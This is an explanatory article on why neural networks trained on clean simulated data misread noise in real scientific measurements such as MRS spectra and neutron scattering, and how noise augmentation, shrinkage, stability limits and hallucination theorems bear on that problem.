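# Neural networks trained on clean simulations and applied to noisy measurements: why they misread noise, and what adding noise during training achieves

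## Simulated training data, measurement noise and noise augmentation

Many scientific instruments measure what a researcher wants to know only indirectly. A magnetic resonance scanner, for example, can record a spectrum (a curve of signal strength against frequency) when the researcher wants the concentrations of the chemicals that produced it. A neural network can make this conversion in a fraction of a second after training on many curves paired with their correct answers. Most laboratories lack enough real measurements with known answers, so they simulate the training examples from physics. Real recordings always contain noise, and a network trained only on noise-free simulations can mistake random fluctuations for signal. It may report a wrong concentration, pick the wrong category or break up a line that should be continuous. The usual remedy is noise augmentation, in which random noise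 is added to the simulated inputs during training while the correct answers stay the same.

### Why the training data are simulated

In machine learning, a label is the correct answer attached to an example. Simulated data come with exact labels, because the researcher picks the answer first and computes the curve from it. Labels for real measurements are harder to get. Ma, Shermer and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap in MRS Quantification*, trained networks to measure five brain chemicals by magnetic resonance spectroscopy (MRS). Their main target was GABA, a neurotransmitter whose weak signal lies partly underneath stronger ones. Brain scans have no labels, since nobody knows the true concentrations in a living brain. Labelled spectra can come from phantoms, which are test objects that hold a solution or gel of known composition, but each phantom takes preparation, calibration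 and scanner time. The team had 112 phantoms, which gave 144 spectra, and trained its final networks on 100,000 simulated spectra.

Other fields have the same shortage. DEER experiments measure nanometre distances between unpaired electrons, for instance at two tagged points on a protein. The true distances are "rarely known exactly", so Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018) computed millions of synthetic signals for training in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*. X-ray laser pulses differ unpredictably from shot to shot. In *Artificial intelligence for online characterization of ultrashort X-ray free-electron laser pulses*, Dingel, Otto and colleagues (2022) trained on four million simulated detector images and had no true labels for the experimental ones.

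### From a physical model to a real curve

A forward model is the calculation that turns known physical parameters into the signal an ideal instrument would record. In the GABA project it starts from quantum mechanics. The team solved the Schrödinger equation for each molecule under the scanner's sequence of radio pulses, which gave one spectrum *b* per chemical. A mixture with concentrations *c* then has the spectrum

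F(c) = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c₅b₅.

They drew the five concentrations between 0 and 1, computed the sum, and stored the curve together with the concentrations that had produced it.

Working backwards, from a recorded curve to the parameters behind it, is an inverse problem. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, write the standard linear version as

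y = A x₀ + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ η,

where x₀ is the unknown, A the forward model, e the noise and η a limit on the noise's total size. The task is to recover x₀ from y. This is often much harder than the forward calculation, because very different answers can produce nearly identical signals. Where the peaks of GABA and creatine overlap, a little more of one and a little less of the other may leave the curve almost unchanged. In the electron-distance experiment, as Worswick and colleagues point out, an infinitesimally small change in the signal can cause a finite change in the recovered distances. Noise supplies changes of this size in every measurement.

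During training, the network receives a simulated spectrum and outputs five concentrations, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between these outputs and the stored answer. Ma and colleagues tested the two networks they had designed on 2,000 simulated spectra kept out of training. The average errors in GABA concentration were 0.024 and 0.026, on a scale where the most abundant chemical counts as 1. The team then tested the same networks on the real phantom spectra, after putting them through matching alignment and scaling steps, and the average errors rose to 0.203 and 0.161.

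A lack of noise in the training data cannot fully explain the errors on phantom spectra, since the team had already added noise to the simulated spectra. The errors came partly from peak width, which was 2 Hz for every simulated peak but ranged from about 1 to 10 Hz in the phantoms. Retraining with widths drawn from that range reduced the GABA errors to 0.161 and 0.151, still several times the error on simulations.

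The training distribution is the population of examples a network trains on, including how often each kind occurs. The people who simulate the data determine this distribution when they choose the forward model and the ranges of its parameters. Distribution shift is any difference between that population and the data the network is later used on. Noise and peak width can both cause shift, and a single accuracy score usually combines their effects. *Machine Learning for Charge State Characterization of Isolated Double Quantum Dots* (2026) reports a network that was right on 61.4% of real images after training on synthetic ones, and on 95.3% after further training on hand-labelled real images. The 34-point difference measures the total shift, but not how much of it is due to noise.

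The mismatch between simulated and real data, often called the *domain gap*, can involve more than the appearance of the inputs. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) points out that in astronomy it also changes the relation between inputs and labels, so adding random noise cannot remove it. The forward model may lack some physics. *Machine-learning test of the single-ion model for dd excitations in cuprates* (2026) uses this possibility as a diagnostic. Its network makes accurate predictions on synthetic spectra, so unstable predictions on real ones may indicate contributions that the physical model leaves out.

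### Random noise and systematic errors

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, divides measurement error into two components. Random error varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and its long-run average is generally taken to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably, so averaging repeats reduces only the random error. Each phantom spectrum in the GABA project combines 160 repeats, which cuts independent random noise by a factor of about 12.6 (the square root of 160) but does not correct a distorted baseline. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), signal strength divided by noise strength, reflects only the random component.

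Random noise comes in several patterns, and a noise model is the statistical recipe that imitates one of them.

- Gaussian noise scatters each reading around its true value in a bell curve. The thermal jostling of electrons in the detector's circuits produces it, and so does any sum of many small independent disturbances.
- Poisson noise, or counting noise, arises because photons, neutrons and electrons arrive one at a time and at random. A detector that expects N counts scatters by about √N, which is 1% at 10,000 counts and 10% at 100, so the faint parts of a curve suffer most.
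- 1/f noise grows stronger towards low frequencies, so neighbouring readings wander up or down together. In semiconductor devices a common cause is electric charge hopping in and out of defects at many different rates.

Measurements can also contain systematic errors. An uneven magnetic field broadens the peaks of a spectrum, stray scattering adds a sloping background to a curve, and a slightly tilted sample shifts a curve sideways. *Neural network analysis of neutron and X-ray reflectivity data* (Greco, Starostin and colleagues, 2022) reports that such shifts, among other faults, can badly mislead a network.

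Simulations most often use Gaussian noise, sometimes with little justification. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of electrical impedance tomography (imaging the inside of a body from voltages on its surface), accepts independent Gaussian noise when equipment is carefully calibrated and readings are averaged. It adds that these conditions are rare in electrical imaging, because movement and changing electrode contact disturb many readings at once. Two decades later, *Fast Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ramsey Characterization using a Physics-Informed Neural Network* (2026) describes a similar problem in diamond sensors, where added Gaussian noise reproduces part of the random scatter but misses slow drift, changes in contrast and the quirks of individual devices. Slow drift is hard to classify as either random or constant error, since it is random over a day but nearly constant over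 a minute. *Learning Hamiltonians for solid-state quantum simulators* (2026) warps the whole map to simulate charge noise and drift, and adds a separate term for instrument noise.

### The inverse crime

Researchers usually test a new inversion method on synthetic data before real data. If they generate those data with the same forward model that the method assumes, and add no noise, the method may recover the right answer just by reversing the calculation that produced them. David Colton and Rainer Kress named this the "inverse crime" in their textbook on scattering theory, and warned that it leads to trivial inversions. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* treats such a run as a reasonable first check for programming errors. For further tests, it recommends simulated noise and an independent forward model, or at least a much finer computational grid.

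Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, partly defends using the same model to simulate data and to invert them. Suppose we want to locate a mirror at position φ from the reflection of a wave with wavenumber k (its number of radians per unit of length). Even with identical models and no noise, every position φ + nπ/k, for any whole number n, fits the data equally well. Testing with identical models reveals this ambiguity, and repeating the test at another frequency resolves it, because only the true position fits at both. Wirgin also shows that different models can cause errors even without noise. If the data follow a₁φ + a₂φ² and the inversion assumes only a₁φ, the relative error is |a₂φ/a₁|. A failure under mismatched models can therefore reflect the mismatch as well as the method. Using identical models helps diagnose a problem's ambiguities, but this gives no reason to trust a score obtained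 on matched, noiseless data.

Machine learning researchers use the term "inverse crime" more broadly. Genzel and colleagues apply it to training a network on noiseless data, which their experiments link to unstable reconstructions at higher noise levels. *AdjointFlow* (2026) keeps closer to the older sense. It trains on waves simulated with an eighth-order accurate numerical scheme but tests on data from less accurate fourth- and sixth-order schemes. A similar problem occurs in Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials from the laser light they scatter. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Raman Spectroscopy Across Open-Source Datasets* (2026) describes a network trained on 40,000 synthetic spectra, all altered copies of five real ones, and tested on 5,000 more copies of the same five.

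### Noise augmentation, step by step

Noise augmentation, also called jittering or noise injection, changes only the input side of training:

1. Take a clean simulated input F(p) and its known answer p.
2. Draw a noise level s at random from a chosen range.
3. Draw fresh random noise n, one number for each data point.
4. Add them to get the noisy input F(p) + s·n.
5. Run the network on the noisy input and compare its output with the clean answer p.
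6. Update the weights to reduce the difference.
7. Go on to the next example. On every further pass through the data (an epoch), draw a new level and new noise for each one.

The procedure searches for weights of the network f that make the average of ‖f(F(p) + s·n) − p‖² small over all answers, levels and noise draws. The fresh draws in step 7 matter because a network with enough weights can memorise a fixed noisy copy, including its fluctuations. When the noise changes at each pass, only the underlying curve stays the same.

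*Atomic-scale Imaging of Time Reversal Breaking Supercurrents in Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8* (2026), a study of a copper-oxide superconductor, adds noise to the simulated spectra used to train its neural network. Training converged more slowly than on clean spectra, but the network was better at estimating physical parameters from experimental spectra.

The recipe does not specify the type of noise, how to define its level or what range of levels to use, and practice varies on all three.

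| Study | Type of noise | Level as a fraction of | Range in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atomic-scale Imaging of Time Reversal Breaking Supercurrents in Bi2Sr2CaCu2O8* | Gaussian | the spectrum's mean value | 0.5% to 15%, even on a logarithmic scale |
| Ma and colleagues | Gaussian, added before conversion to a spectrum | the tallest peak | 0 to 3%, uniform |
| Worswick and colleagues | Gaussian | the depth of the signal's oscillation | 0 to a maximum of 5–10% |
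| Dingel and colleagues | uniform | the brightest pixel | up to ±30% |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* criticizes "5% random noise" as ambiguous, because it may mean 5% of the largest reading or 5% of each reading. If a curve has one peak of height 1 and another of height 0.02, noise at 5% of the largest reading has a size of 0.05 and hides the small peak, while noise at 5% of each reading has a size of only 0.001 at that peak and hardly shows. The distribution of noise levels within the range also matters. The superconductor study draws them on a logarithmic scale, so half fall below about 2.7%, whereas a uniform draw between the same limits would put only about 15% there.

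A laboratory can check its range of training noise against real data. Ma and colleagues estimated the noise in their phantom spectra from regions that contain no signal. The median was 1.4%, and about 80% of the spectra fell inside the training range. The other 30 spectra were noisier than anything in training. Systematic effects can also be added to the simulated data if they are modelled. *Compositional neural networks for multimodal X-ray and neutron scattering inversion* (2026) applies random shifts, intensity scalings and constant backgrounds to each simulated curve, then adds Gaussian noise.

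### What misreading noise means

Different networks misread noise in different ways. A classifier chooses among fixed categories, so its output changes abruptly at the boundary between two of them. Noise that pushes an input across this boundary produces a wrong label, sometimes with high confidence, but otherwise the label stays the same.

A network that estimates numbers has no such threshold, so a small chance bump where GABA's peak should be raises the reported concentration a little, and a larger bump raises it more. Training with noise can also introduce errors. Dingel and colleagues saw estimates drift towards the middle of the training range when the detector image held too little information.

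When a network outputs an image, noise in the measurement may cause it to add a feature that the object lacks, erase a faint one, or leave gaps in a vessel or crystal line. The average error over all pixels can stay low despite these local errors, because a gap of a few pixels barely changes it.

What a successful test shows depends on where the test data came from. *Approaching the Inverse Neutron Scattering Problem with Neural Networks* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to simulated spectra at levels of 0, 5 and 10%. This tests whether the networks cope with that kind of noise, but only measurements with independently known answers can show whether the simulated noise and the forward model resemble laboratory conditions. The best GABA networks performed almost identically on simulated spectra, and differences between them appeared only on the phantoms.

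## Mathematical analysis: why clean training amplifies noise and what added noise changes

Training on clean simulations constrains a network's output only at inputs the simulation can produce, and a noisy measurement is almost never one of them. In the GABA project, five concentrations determine each clean spectrum, so clean spectra vary in only five independent ways, however many data points they contain. Noise varies in as many ways as there are data points. Most of it pushes a spectrum into regions where training did not constrain the output. The small remainder moves the spectrum close to another clean spectrum with a different correct answer. Training did constrain the network's response to these changes, and sometimes the output had to change very steeply. Simple linear networks show both effects exactly.

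### Directions that clean data leave free

Suppose two detectors record the same quantity p, so that every clean measurement is (p, p). A linear network outputs a·y₁ + b·y₂, where y₁ and y₂ are the two readings and a and b are its weights. Any weights with a + b = 1 give the correct output, p, for every clean input. Weights of ½ and ½, which average the two readings, meet this condition, and so do weights of 10 and −9.

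If each detector adds independent noise of variance σ², the mean squared error of the output is (a² + b²)σ². That is 0.5σ² for the averaging network and 181σ² for the other. Both have zero training error on clean data, so training does not favor either. Gradient descent, the standard way to adjust weights, changes a and b by equal amounts at every step here, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

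Adding noise during training removes this freedom. If p has mean 0 and variance 1, the average training error becomes (a + b − 1)² + σ²(a² + b²), which has a single minimum at a = b = 1/(2 + σ²). Even a tiny amount of training noise therefore leads to the averaging solution. In a deep network, the response in the free directions depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser, and no simple formula predicts it. The next section describes experiments in which Genzel and colleagues measured how large the errors can become.

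### Weak components

Noise also acts in the directions where clean data vary. Singular value decomposition splits any linear forward model into independent components, and the instrument multiplies each one by its own measurement strength s (its singular value). The instrument barely responds to components with small s, such as the balance between two chemicals whose peaks overlap.

Take two components, x₁ and x₂, with strengths 1 and 0.01. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 across the training examples, and the noise e has a standard deviation of 0.01 in both readings:

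y₁ = x₁ + e₁

y₂ = 0.01·x₂ + e₂

A linear network multiplies each reading by a gain g. Clean training gives g = 1/s, which is 1 for the strong component and 100 for the weak one. The strong component then has a mean squared error of 0.0001. For the weak one, the gain turns noise of size 0.01 into noise of size 1, so the mean squared error is 1.0, the same as if the network always reported the average, 0.

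With training noise of standard deviation σ, the average training error for one component is

(1 − s·g)² + g²σ².

The first term is the part of the signal the network gets wrong, and the second is the noise it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives g = s/(s² + σ²), with a remaining error of σ²/(s² + σ²). Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025) derive the general version in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*. If a component has average squared size Π and noise variance Δ, the learned gain is sΠ/(Πs² + Δ) and the error is ΠΔ/(Πs² + Δ).

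The table applies this to the example. The measurements always have noise of 0.01, and only the training noise changes.

| Training noise | Gain, weak component | Error, weak component | Gain, strong component | Error, strong component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 (the true level) | 50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.0002 |

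Training with noise at a tenth of the true level or at ten times the true level gives the same mean squared error on the weak component, 0.98, for opposite reasons. With too little training noise, the network outputs the true value plus random scatter as large as the signal. With too much, it outputs about 1% of the true value. The mean squared error alone doesn't show which failure has occurred. The strong component barely changes in either case, so a laboratory that checked only its strongest peaks could miss a tenfold error in the training noise.

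### Shrinkage

Even at the correct training noise level, the network recovers only half of the weak component on average, because 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. A true value of 2 gives estimates scattered around 1. This effect, called shrinkage, pulls uncertain values towards the average of the training examples, so an unusual sample looks more ordinary than it is, while an average one is unaffected. Dingel and colleagues saw a drift towards the middle of the training range in their X-ray pulses, which fits this pattern.

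Shrinkage behaves like a systematic error, so averaging the network's outputs does not remove it. Suppose we measure one sample 100 times, analyse each measurement separately and average the 100 answers. The clean-trained network then has an error of 0.01, because its scatter averages out. The network trained at the correct noise level still has an error of about 0.25, nearly all of it shrinkage. It is better to average the raw readings first, which cuts their noise to 0.001, and to use a network trained at that lower level, which has an error just under 0.01. The training noise should match the noise in the data that the network will receive, after any averaging.

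Shrinkage also depends on the range of simulated samples. If the weak component's variance in the training set is 4 instead of 1, the formula gives a gain of 80 and the network outputs 80% of the true value. But for real samples with a variance of 1, the error rises from 0.50 to 0.68 because more noise gets through.

Shrinkage disappears as measurements improve. Burger and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on the noise, that the total error falls to zero as the noise does, provided the training noise keeps matching it. In their analysis, the signal's average squared size in component n falls off as n⁻ᵃ, and the noise variance divided by s² grows as δ²nᵇ, where δ is the noise level. The error is then at most proportional to δ raised to the power 2(a − 1)/(a + b), which can shrink slowly. With a = b = 2, cutting the noise level by a factor of 100 lowers this bound only tenfold. The error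 also falls more slowly for a sample with more of its content in the weak components than the training examples had.

### The trade-off between accuracy and stability

A more elaborate network might seem able to avoid this choice between noisy and shrunken answers. Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, prove a limit that applies to every continuous method, including any neural network with a continuous output. They treat linear problems with at least as many readings as unknowns, and define two quantities:

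- η is the method's largest error on any clean measurement, so a small η means high accuracy.
- C is the largest value of (error with noise − η)/‖e‖, over all signals and all disturbances e up to a chosen size. The method is stable if C is below 1, which means that noise never adds more than its own size to the error.

The proof considers two objects, x and x′, whose clean measurements differ by a small amount ẽ. The clean measurement of x′ is also a possible noisy measurement of x. The network gives one output for it, and that output must lie within η of x′ if the network is accurate on clean data. It is then at least ‖x − x′‖ − η away from x. Dividing by the size of the noise gives

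C ≥ (‖A†ẽ‖ − 2η)/‖ẽ‖,

where A† is the exact inverse of the forward model, so A†ẽ is the change in the object that corresponds to ẽ.

In the two-component example, a change of 1 in the weak component moves the measurement by only 0.01. A network with a clean error of 0.01 must therefore have C of at least (1 − 0.02)/0.01 = 98. To be stable against noise of that size, it needs a clean error above 0.495, about half the weak component's standard deviation. At one extreme, the exact inverse has η = 0 and C = 100. At the other, a program that always returns the average is perfectly stable but useless. Noise augmentation produces a network between these extremes, and no training method can achieve both low clean error and stability.

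### Bishop's result: added noise acts as a penalty on steepness

The gain formula covers only linear networks. For nonlinear ones, Bishop showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995) that training with a small amount of input noise has nearly the same effect as penalizing the network's slopes. Let u be the clean input, f(u) the network's output and t the correct answer. The noise n is independent at each data point, with mean zero and variance σ². Angle brackets denote an average over examples and noise.

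1. The training error with noise is Ẽ = ½⟨(f(u + n) − t)²⟩.

2. For small noise, a Taylor series approximates the output:
f(u + n) ≈ f(u) + Σᵢ nᵢfᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ nᵢnⱼfᵢⱼ.
Here fᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to data point i, and fᵢⱼ are the second derivatives, which measure how the output bends.

3. Squaring and averaging removes every term with a single nᵢ, because the noise has mean zero. The average of nᵢnⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. To order σ², this leaves
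Ẽ ≈ E + (σ²/2)⟨Σᵢ fᵢ²⟩ + (σ²/2)⟨(f − t) Σᵢ fᵢᵢ⟩,
where E is the ordinary error on clean inputs.

4. The last term is awkward, since it can be negative without limit, but it drops out. The function that minimises E gives the mean correct answer for each input, and a little noise moves the minimum by an amount of order σ². At the minimum, f − t therefore averages to order σ² for each input, and the whole term is of order σ⁴.

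The result is

Ẽ ≈ E + (σ²/2)⟨Σᵢ fᵢ²⟩.

(Bishop's printed formula has an extra ½ in the curvature term, which doesn't matter once that term drops out.) The second part is a Tikhonov penalty, a standard tool for stabilising inverse problems. It penalises steep responses in every input direction, including those that clean data don't constrain, which explains why even slight noise led to the averaging solution for the two detectors. The penalty's strength is proportional to the noise variance, so doubling the noise level quadruples it.

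For a linear network, the Taylor series has no terms beyond the first derivative, so the penalty is exact at any noise level. Adding it to the clean error gives (1 − s·g)² + g²σ², the same expression that produced the gain of 50.

Bishop repeats the derivation for classifiers trained with the cross-entropy error, which compares predicted probabilities with the true category. Each squared slope is then multiplied by 1/(y(1 − y)), where y is the predicted probability. If the network computes y as the usual logistic function of an internal score, this is the same as weighting the score's squared slope by y(1 − y). This weight is largest at y = 0.5, the boundary between two categories.

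The approximation requires noise that is small compared with the distance over which the slope of the network's output changes noticeably, which rules out a classifier with an abrupt boundary. The derivation also assumes a large data set and a network flexible enough to output the mean correct answer.

Bishop also proposes a shortcut, which is to train without noise and then apply a single correction to the weights, proportional to σ². This can fail on ill-posed problems, in which small changes in the data cause large changes in the answer. In the two-component example, the correction changes the weak gain from 1/s to 1/s − σ²/s³. The result is 100 − 100 = 0 instead of the correct 50 at the true noise level, and −9,900 instead of 0.99 at ten times that level. The shortcut works only if σ is much smaller than s. Minimising the penalised error directly still gives the right answer, because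 this network is linear.

### Larger noise blurs the target

Three years before Bishop's paper, Reed, Marks and Oh, in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, had described the effect of noise without assuming that it is small. A noisy input z may come from any clean input z − n. The best output is therefore the average of the correct answers for all those clean inputs, weighted by the probability p(n) of the noise:

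t*(z) = ∫ t(z − n) p(n) dn.

A network trained with added noise learns the true target function blurred by that noise. If the correct category switches from 0 to 1 at an input of zero, and the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, the network learns a smooth rise instead of a jump. Its output is 16% at −0.1, 50% at zero and 84% at +0.1. The blur averages the answers for nearby inputs, treating each input as a whole. Smoothing a spectrum before analysis instead averages neighbouring points within one curve, which can flatten narrow peaks.

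The formula holds only if the training inputs cover the input space evenly, which simulated data rarely do. Otherwise, each possible clean input needs a weight for how often it occurs in training. For example, the weak component's clean target is the straight line 100·y₂, and blurring a straight line with symmetric noise returns the same line. With even coverage, the gain would therefore stay at 100. It drops to 50 because the training examples have limited spread, so the result depends on the simulated parameter ranges as well as the noise level.

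Reed and colleagues also worked out what averaging over noise does to a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Each hidden unit produces a smooth step, and the length ‖w‖ of its weight vector sets the steepness. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ reduces that length, on average, to

‖w‖/√(1 + σ²‖w‖²).

At σ = 0.1, a length of 1 becomes 0.995 and a length of 100 becomes 9.95. Gentle responses stay almost unchanged, and no unit can be steeper than 1/σ. The team compared this formula with direct averaging over 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a 64 × 64 grid and found a typical difference of 0.0145. On a personal computer of the time, the averaging took about 20 hours and the formula took a few seconds. The exact formula does not extend to networks with more layers.

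### Worst-case noise

Random noise spreads its energy over all directions, so little of it falls on the direction that a network amplifies most. Worst-case noise puts all its energy there. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, asked whether training with random noise also protects against this. They measured robustness by

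R(ε) = average over examples of the maximum, over all ‖e‖ ≤ ε, of ‖f(y + e) − x‖².

The direct way to make R(ε) small is adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging disturbance to each example during training. This search requires a lot of computation.

Their theorem covers denoising, where the measurement is the signal itself plus Gaussian noise. The signal has n data points but lies in a subspace of d dimensions, meaning that it varies in only d independent ways. The theorem finds the best estimator among linear ones with a symmetric matrix, for large d. To simplify the formulas, let the signal's average energy (its squared length) be 1, and let v be the energy of the measurement noise that falls inside the subspace. For ε below 1, the best estimator discards everything outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by

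α = [1 − ε√v/√(1 + v − ε²)]/(1 + v).

Once ε reaches 1, the disturbance can cancel the signal completely, and the best estimator always outputs zero.

Ordinary training with added Gaussian noise also gives a projection followed by shrinkage, with the factor 1/(1 + v + w), where w is the energy of the added noise inside the subspace. The two estimators are identical if

w = [ε²v + ε√v·√(1 + v − ε²)]/(1 − ε²).

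For linear denoising, a laboratory can therefore calculate, without adversarial search, a noise level that gives the best possible worst-case performance. Training with that much noise lowers accuracy on ordinary data, where the mean squared error becomes v/(1 + v − ε²).

When v = 0.1 and ε² = 0.1, the formula gives w ≈ 0.12, so the added noise is slightly stronger than the noise already in the measurements. Adding it lowers the shrinkage factor from 0.91 to 0.82. The worst-case error falls by about 5%, from 0.347 to 0.331, while the ordinary error rises by 10%, from 0.091 to 0.100. The protection is modest here because the denoiser trained without added noise was already fairly stable.

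The result does not carry over fully to other inverse problems. In denoising, every component inside the subspace has the same measurement strength, so the estimator needs only one number, α, and one noise level can set it. When strengths differ, each component needs its own gain. Training with equal noise at every data point gives gains of the form s/(s² + c), where s is the component's measurement strength and c is the same for all components. The best worst-case gains depend on s in a different way, so no single noise level produces all of them. Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for these gains and support it with simulations. In a simulation with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, training with added noise came close to the conjectured optimum but did not reach it.

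The team then tested U-nets, convolutional networks that compress an image and expand it again, on three tasks. They trained the denoising and deblurring networks on about 34,000 natural images. For the third task, reconstructing magnetic resonance images from a quarter of the usual data, they used about 31,000 knee-scan slices. For each task, they compared standard training, adversarial training and training with added noise.

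- In denoising, added noise gave about the same worst-case error as adversarial training and a lower ordinary error. Training took 3.0 hours on a graphics processor, against 9.7 hours for adversarial training. The best noise levels, which the team found by trial, followed the theoretical formula closely.
- In deblurring and magnetic resonance imaging, the standard networks were much more sensitive to worst-case noise. Added noise reduced the damage, but adversarial training reduced it further.
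- Against larger disturbances, the networks trained with added noise tended to produce smoother images than the adversarially trained ones, most noticeably in deblurring.

The standard denoising and deblurring networks were also trained on noisy measurements, so for these two tasks the comparison measures the benefit of extra noise and does not show how a network trained on perfectly clean data would behave.

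### The wrong kind of noise

Most of these results assume white noise, which is equally strong everywhere and independent from one data point to the next. Real noise, such as 1/f noise, often has neither property. Banert, Brauer and colleagues (2025), in *Why the noise model matters*, compared several reconstruction methods with the best possible affine one (a linear map plus a constant). Each method balances agreement with the data against a penalty that it learns from examples. If training also adjusts how much weight each reading gets, all the methods reach the optimum. If they instead measure agreement with a plain sum of squares, they can fall short of it when the noise is not white, even after training on examples with that noise.

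A network that maps readings directly to answers has no such built-in sum of squares, so it can learn the right weights from its training examples, but only if the simulated noise has the right pattern. Suppose the real noise in the weak component is 0.03, three times what the simulation assumed. The gain of 50 then gives a mean squared error of 2.5, far worse than guessing the average. The correct gain of 10 would give an error of 0.9.

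### Details that the noise hides

Added noise also cannot restore information that the measurement never captured. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) studies realistic-looking details that appear in a reconstruction but not in the object. It defines the feasible set of a measurement as all the realistic objects that could have produced it, given a limit on the size of the noise. In the two-component example with a noise limit of 0.01, a reading of y₂ = 0 fits every value of x₂ between −1 and 1. Any single estimate of x₂ is therefore wrong by at least 1 for at least one end of that range.

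Their theorem concerns methods that always output realistic objects. If such a method gives nearly the same output for every allowed disturbance of a measurement, then for some object and some noise it adds a false detail whose size can approach half the width of the feasible set. Training with added noise encourages this stability, so the team concludes that it does not protect against hallucinations. It may still help indirectly by making the network less accurate, since reconstructing certain objects too accurately can cause hallucinations.

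The theorem proves that such cases exist, but does not estimate how often they occur. It also assumes that the network's outputs are realistic. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to output an average of the candidates, and the average of two realistic images is often a blur that resembles neither. The theorem does not apply to a network that blurs away the detail in this way.

Iagaru and colleagues conclude that researchers must change the problem to remove the ambiguity, for example by recording more data or reducing the noise. They also give a way to estimate the ambiguity before training a network. For each measurement, an algorithm collects the example objects whose clean signals lie within the noise limit and finds the largest distance between any two of them. Any method's worst error is at least half that distance. Laboratories that train on simulations already have the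 pairs of objects and clean signals needed for this calculation.

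## Experiments with simulated noise in both training and test

Exact formulas exist only for simple networks, so researchers study deep ones by experiment, often entirely in simulation. The researcher simulates clean signals, trains one network on them unchanged and another on noisy versions, and then tests both on new simulated signals with noise added at chosen levels. Because the right answers are known, the researcher can plot each network's error against the noise level. If the networks differ only in their training noise, the gap between their curves measures the effect of that noise.

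These experiments test a network only against noise that the researcher thought to simulate. Researchers usually generate the test noise the same way as the training noise, so a network can score well and still fail on disturbances that the simulation leaves out.

### How errors grow after clean training

Neutrons passing through a magnetic crystal lose energy to waves in its magnetism, and the pattern of losses depends on how strongly the atoms' magnetic moments are coupled. *Approaching the Inverse Neutron Scattering Problem with Neural Networks* describes networks trained to recover these couplings from simulated spectra. The simulations covered about 4.2 million honeycomb-shaped magnets, each with its own combination of eight couplings. Each input held 1,024 numbers, the energies and intensities of two kinds of wave at 256 momenta. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.05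 or 0.10 times the spectrum's spread of energies for the energy values, and the same multiple of its largest intensity for the intensity values.

A network trained on clean spectra had an average relative error of 0.6% on clean test spectra, 10.2% at noise 0.05 and 20.5% at noise 0.10. The error grew roughly in proportion to the noise, with no threshold below which noise had no effect. Three quite different architectures trained and tested at noise 0.05 all had errors between 3.5% and 4.0%.

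Rodimkov, Bhadoria and colleagues (2021), in *Towards ML-Based Diagnostics of Laser–Plasma Interactions*, ran a similar comparison on a harder kind of noise. An intense laser pulse turns a solid target into plasma, which gives off extreme-ultraviolet light. From the spectrum of that light, the networks had to estimate the laser's angle, its phase (where the light wave's peaks fall within the pulse) and the thickness of the plasma layer that forms before the main pulse arrives. The team ran 14,415 simulations on a grid of these three parameters. At each frequency, they set the noise to the spread among spectra from neighbouring grid points, so it was about as large as the change caused by moving one step in the parameters. The table gives the average errors as percentages of each parameter's largest value.

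| Training data | Test data | Phase | Angle | Plasma thickness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Clean | Noisy | 18.7 | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 7.6 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| Noisy, reduced to 40 components | Noisy | 5.4 | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Clean at first, then gradually noisier | Noisy | 4.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |

The last row is almost as good as the first, so the noise had destroyed little of the information in the spectra. The network trained on clean spectra failed because it used that information badly. The fourth row comes from principal component analysis, which describes each spectrum by the 40 patterns that vary most across the data set and discards the rest, including much of the noise.

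Rodimkov and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the gradual schedule, in which the noise rose to full strength in five steps of 40 epochs. But this network also trained for longer and on five noisy copies of each spectrum, while the network in the third row seems to have trained on a single noisy copy, whose fluctuations it could partly memorise. A fair test of the schedule would give both networks fresh noise and equal training time.

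### Image reconstruction under worst-case noise

Genzel and colleagues tested their networks with worst-case noise as well as random noise. For each test image, they started from a random disturbance of limited size and adjusted it step by step to increase the reconstruction error. They repeated the search from several starting points and kept the most damaging result. They defined the noise level as the length of the disturbance vector divided by the length of the clean measurement vector, and measured the image error in the same relative way.

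The same architecture was trained on two tasks, with and without standard Gaussian noise augmentation. The average size of the noise was drawn uniformly between zero and a chosen maximum.

The first task was to reconstruct handwritten digits of 784 pixels from only 300 measurements, each a random weighted sum of all the pixels. The network, ItNet, starts from a rough linear reconstruction, then alternates between a U-Net that cleans up the image and a correction step that brings the image closer to agreement with the measurement. Without training noise, the reconstruction error rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise, but with training noise it did not. Genzel and colleagues found added noise especially useful for iterative networks like this one. This is probably because each correction step feeds the noisy measurement back into the image, so an unstable network can amplify the same disturbance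 several times.

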